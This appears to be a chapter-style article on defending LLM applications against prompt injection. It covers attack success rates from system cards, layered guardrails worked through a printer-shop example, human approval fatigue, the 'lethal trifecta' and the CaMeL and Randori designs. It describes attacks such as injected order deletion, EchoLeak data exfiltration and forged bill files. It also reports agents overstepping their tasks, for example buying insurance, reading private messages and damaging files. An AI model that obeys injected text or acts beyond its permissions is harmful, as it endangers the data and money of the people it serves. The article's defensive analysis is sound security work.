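AI companies now publish some results for repeated attacks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reported the February 2026 figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at prompt injection failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

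These figures also show that real attempts can be far from independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative success rate would exceed 78.6% by the eighth attempt and be extremely close to 100% by the 200th. The likely explanation is that some test situations were easy to attack and others resisted almost everything. The perfect score in the coding environment also calls for some caution, because even if those attempts were independent, 200 failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

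Later Claude models have improved. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios that an attacker eventually broke, attackers failed in almost all of them. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of breaking a scenario. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

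In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 figures for the model's robustness as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If these are rates for single, independent attempts, a direct attacker would need almost 7,000 tries for an even chance of success, while an indirect attacker would need only 24. Someone who plants instructions on a popular web page could get 24 tries in a day without messaging the assistant, because each visit by another person's assistant is a new attempt.

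## Defending the whole system and planning for attacks that succeed

Some attacks get past well-trained models and carefully written prompts, so Huyen's third level of defense is the application around them. *AI Engineering Notes* lists only two measures at this level, limits on database commands and guardrails on inputs and outputs. Huyen's July 2024 post goes into more detail.

### One request on its way through the printer shop

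Suppose a customer gives the printer shop's assistant a phone number, asks when an order will arrive, and adds a command to delete the order's entry.

If the shop uses another company's model, that company would normally receive the phone number with the rest of the message. Huyen suggests a detector that replaces personal details with placeholders and keeps the originals in a dictionary. The model works with the placeholder, and the application puts the real number back if the placeholder appears in the answer. The outside company never receives the number, provided the detector recognized it. But masking doesn't stop the command to delete the order. And if the application also restored numbers in outgoing emails, an attacker could leak the real number by injecting an instruction to email the placeholder to a stranger.

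The next defense is to limit the topics the assistant will discuss. A simple filter blocks messages containing words such as "immigration" or "antivax", and a more sophisticated one uses a model to classify the subject. Either could keep the assistant out of a political argument, but the word filter would also block somebody who wants to print immigration forms. Neither would stop the command to delete the order.

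A filter that looks for injected instructions might catch it. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. Trained classifiers can have a similar weakness. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that rewrites attacks based only on whether earlier versions worked. The PIGuard classifier stopped every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but 28% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. The shop would also have to check the documents and database rows that reach the model later.

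To estimate the delivery date, the assistant might write and run a short program. The shop can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a malicious program away from the shop's other files and servers. Such a program could still do harm with anything the shop has made available inside the sandbox, such as a password for the order database.

If the model now generates a query to delete the order, Huyen's approval rule requires the application to hold it until an employee approves. This works however the attacker worded the command, which is an advantage over checking inputs. But the rule covers only queries that change data, so a query for another customer's address would run without approval. The shop could prevent that by giving the assistant a database login that can read only the current customer's orders.

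Output checks examine the answer before the customer sees it. The problems Huyen lists include toxic language, private information and remarks that could hurt the brand. Such a check could catch another customer's address in the reply, though perhaps not if the model had encoded it. It comes too late to save an order the application has already deleted.

Finally, Huyen tells developers to log everything and, if harmful prompts are rare, suggests using software that flags unusual ones. Logs can show that somebody has sent fifty versions of the same request. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can give an early warning. Monitoring is less likely to catch an attack that works the first time. It may also miss instructions planted on a web page, because the requests that trigger them come from unrelated customers asking ordinary questions.

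### Delay and streamed answers

These checks take time. A minority of teams told Huyen they had decided against guardrails because speed mattered more to them, but most teams considered the added risk worse than the delay. If a check rejects an answer and the application tries again, the customer waits about twice as long. The application can avoid this by requesting two answers at once and choosing the better one, but then the team pays for both.

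Many applications stream an answer, showing each piece as the model writes it. This makes output checks harder because a partial answer is difficult to judge, and customers may see unsafe text before a check can block it. The alternative is to hold back the whole answer until it has been checked, which makes customers wait. Removing text after it appears wouldn't always help. In the EchoLeak attack, the employee's software sent out confidential details as it displayed the answer.

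A company that runs its own model has less need to mask customers' details, because they stay on its own systems. But it has to supply all the guardrails that an outside provider would have included.

### How carefully people approve

Human approval slows work down too, and it protects the database only if the employee reads the request. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

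In a more direct test, Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and the testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

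People outside the software industry also approve many actions they didn't request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 of them to supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task without any attacker involved, for instance by buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who were asked about every action allowed 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Another group wrote standing rules first, but mostly set them to "ask" and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some participants may have wanted the insurance, so these figures don't measure carelessness alone.

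*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

Approval probably works better when requests are rare and easy to understand. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%, because actions inside the sandbox no longer need approval. Huyen's database rule fits this evidence fairly well, because a support assistant mostly looks things up and employees would see few requests. The shop could also describe each request in plain words instead of showing a raw query.

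### Assuming that an attack will succeed

Huyen's rule that harmful actions must not run automatically makes sense only if some attacks will get past every other defense. She compares the model to an intern. A company wouldn't let an intern delete its main database, and it shouldn't let an unreliable model start bank transfers. But she points out that people fail too, and she hopes that security will one day be good enough for autonomous systems.

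David C reaches a similar position through an older idea in computer security, the "confused deputy". This is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises planning as if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use.

He recommends a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. The printer shop's assistant could then do only what the customer could already do on the shop's website. This would settle the order-status case without the system having to recognize an attack. A customer might cancel their own order, if the shop allows that, but not anyone else's.

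David C thinks a language model may be the wrong tool if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which researchers described in the 1990s. SQL injection attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and it took a decade of breaches to bring about safer defaults. He expects a similar wave of attacks if companies add language models to most of their software without designing for prompt injection.

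Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, gave a similar assessment at a conference in June 2026. Fogel said that controls designed for human operators can fail when an agent is at work, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). Lists of pre-approved commands had made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed. In other cases, an agent's own output had changed the limits of its sandbox. Fogel wants login credentials that expire quickly and monitoring that can stop an agent automatically, since an attack can be over in minutes. The logs Huyen recommends would help explain such an attack but, if read only afterward, couldn't stop it.

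### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. He advises people who connect their own tools to an assistant never to combine all three. He distrusts guardrail products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep looking for an attack in the other 5%.

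Willison's rule fills an important gap in Huyen's list because it applies to what an assistant can do with all its tools together. Huyen considers actions one at a time and treats reading as safer than writing. She classes a web search as read-only, so her approval rule for database changes wouldn't cover it. But the attack on Claude's memory leaked private data just by getting Claude to open web pages, so a read-only action can be the last step in stealing data.

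The printer shop's assistant reads messages from strangers and can see order records. If it can also email anyone, it has all three capabilities. The shop could let it email only the address on the customer's account. This restriction causes no delay and doesn't depend on detecting an attack.

The combination can be easy to overlook. Willison describes an official tool for connecting assistants to GitHub that had all three capabilities by itself. It could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and it could publish changes.

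Avoiding the trifecta protects mainly against theft. An injected command to delete orders, for example, requires no outside communication. Meta's "Rule of Two" builds on the same idea and lets an agent have at most two of the three capabilities in a session unless a person approves its actions. Fogel considers both rules useful for limiting damage but incomplete, and says researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the capabilities. A developer would still need Huyen's approval rule for destructive actions.

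### CaMeL

CaMeL goes further by controlling how each piece of data may be used. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, published the design in March 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

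1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags the email with where it came from and who may read it.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. The address inherits the email's tags.
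4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never receives the email. But the instruction can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's 2023 design used the same two-model setup but had no defense against that substitution, so CaMeL adds the tags and the policy check.

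*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking, with comparable task performance. Later tests showed a much larger loss in task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the defense that the paper introduces. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

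Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, also found a large cost when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which tracks data in a similar way. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
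| Randori | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

The policies reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by almost half, although only one attack had succeeded without them. In about two-thirds of the test cases, the attack needed a tool that the original program would never call, so keeping the planning model away from outside text was generally enough. The policies are meant for the remaining cases, such as when an attacker changes the recipient of a payment the user requested. But they also block similar legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file.

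Randori avoids some of this drawback by letting the planning model approve particular uses of outside data before it sees any. Both successful attacks exploited these advance approvals. The user had asked the agent to pay whatever bill a file contained, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking where data comes from can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one stored in the same place. Ma and colleagues likewise found that attacks succeed far more often when a user tells an agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains.

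CaMeL can also lose its guarantee when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that one agent can pass untrusted text to another as part of an instruction, and the second agent then treats the text as its user's own words. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. None succeeded against an extended version that keeps instructions and untrusted data separate as they pass between agents. That version completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest with the strongest models, so it may keep shrinking as models improve.

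CaMeL's advantage over Huyen's guardrails is that it doesn't need to recognize an attack. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users still have to approve some actions.

### The case that training and design are enough

Recent results suggest that prompt injection may be becoming manageable. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code on 72 indirect injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models when the automated classifier was on. Without such safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%, so the models' training seems to account for most of the resistance. Defenses that rely on system design also did well. Attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs against Randori across three language models, and Ma and colleagues found that Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, remained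 effective even against adaptive attacks. These rates compare well with the record of the testers who approved more than 86% of dangerous commands.

The 720 failed attempts in a row may overstate Claude's resistance. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who could adapt them to the newer ones might do better. The ten attempts at each scenario also tend to have similar results. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as a single test, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automated review, so a developer can't assume that every leading model is as resistant as Claude.

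Willison considers even 99% a failing grade in security. How much the remaining attacks matter depends on how much harm one could do. At these rates, a shop could reasonably let a strong model draft replies to customers, since a bad draft does little harm. But a single successful attack could destroy the order table, so asking an employee before changing it is still worth the delay. Despite its results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.
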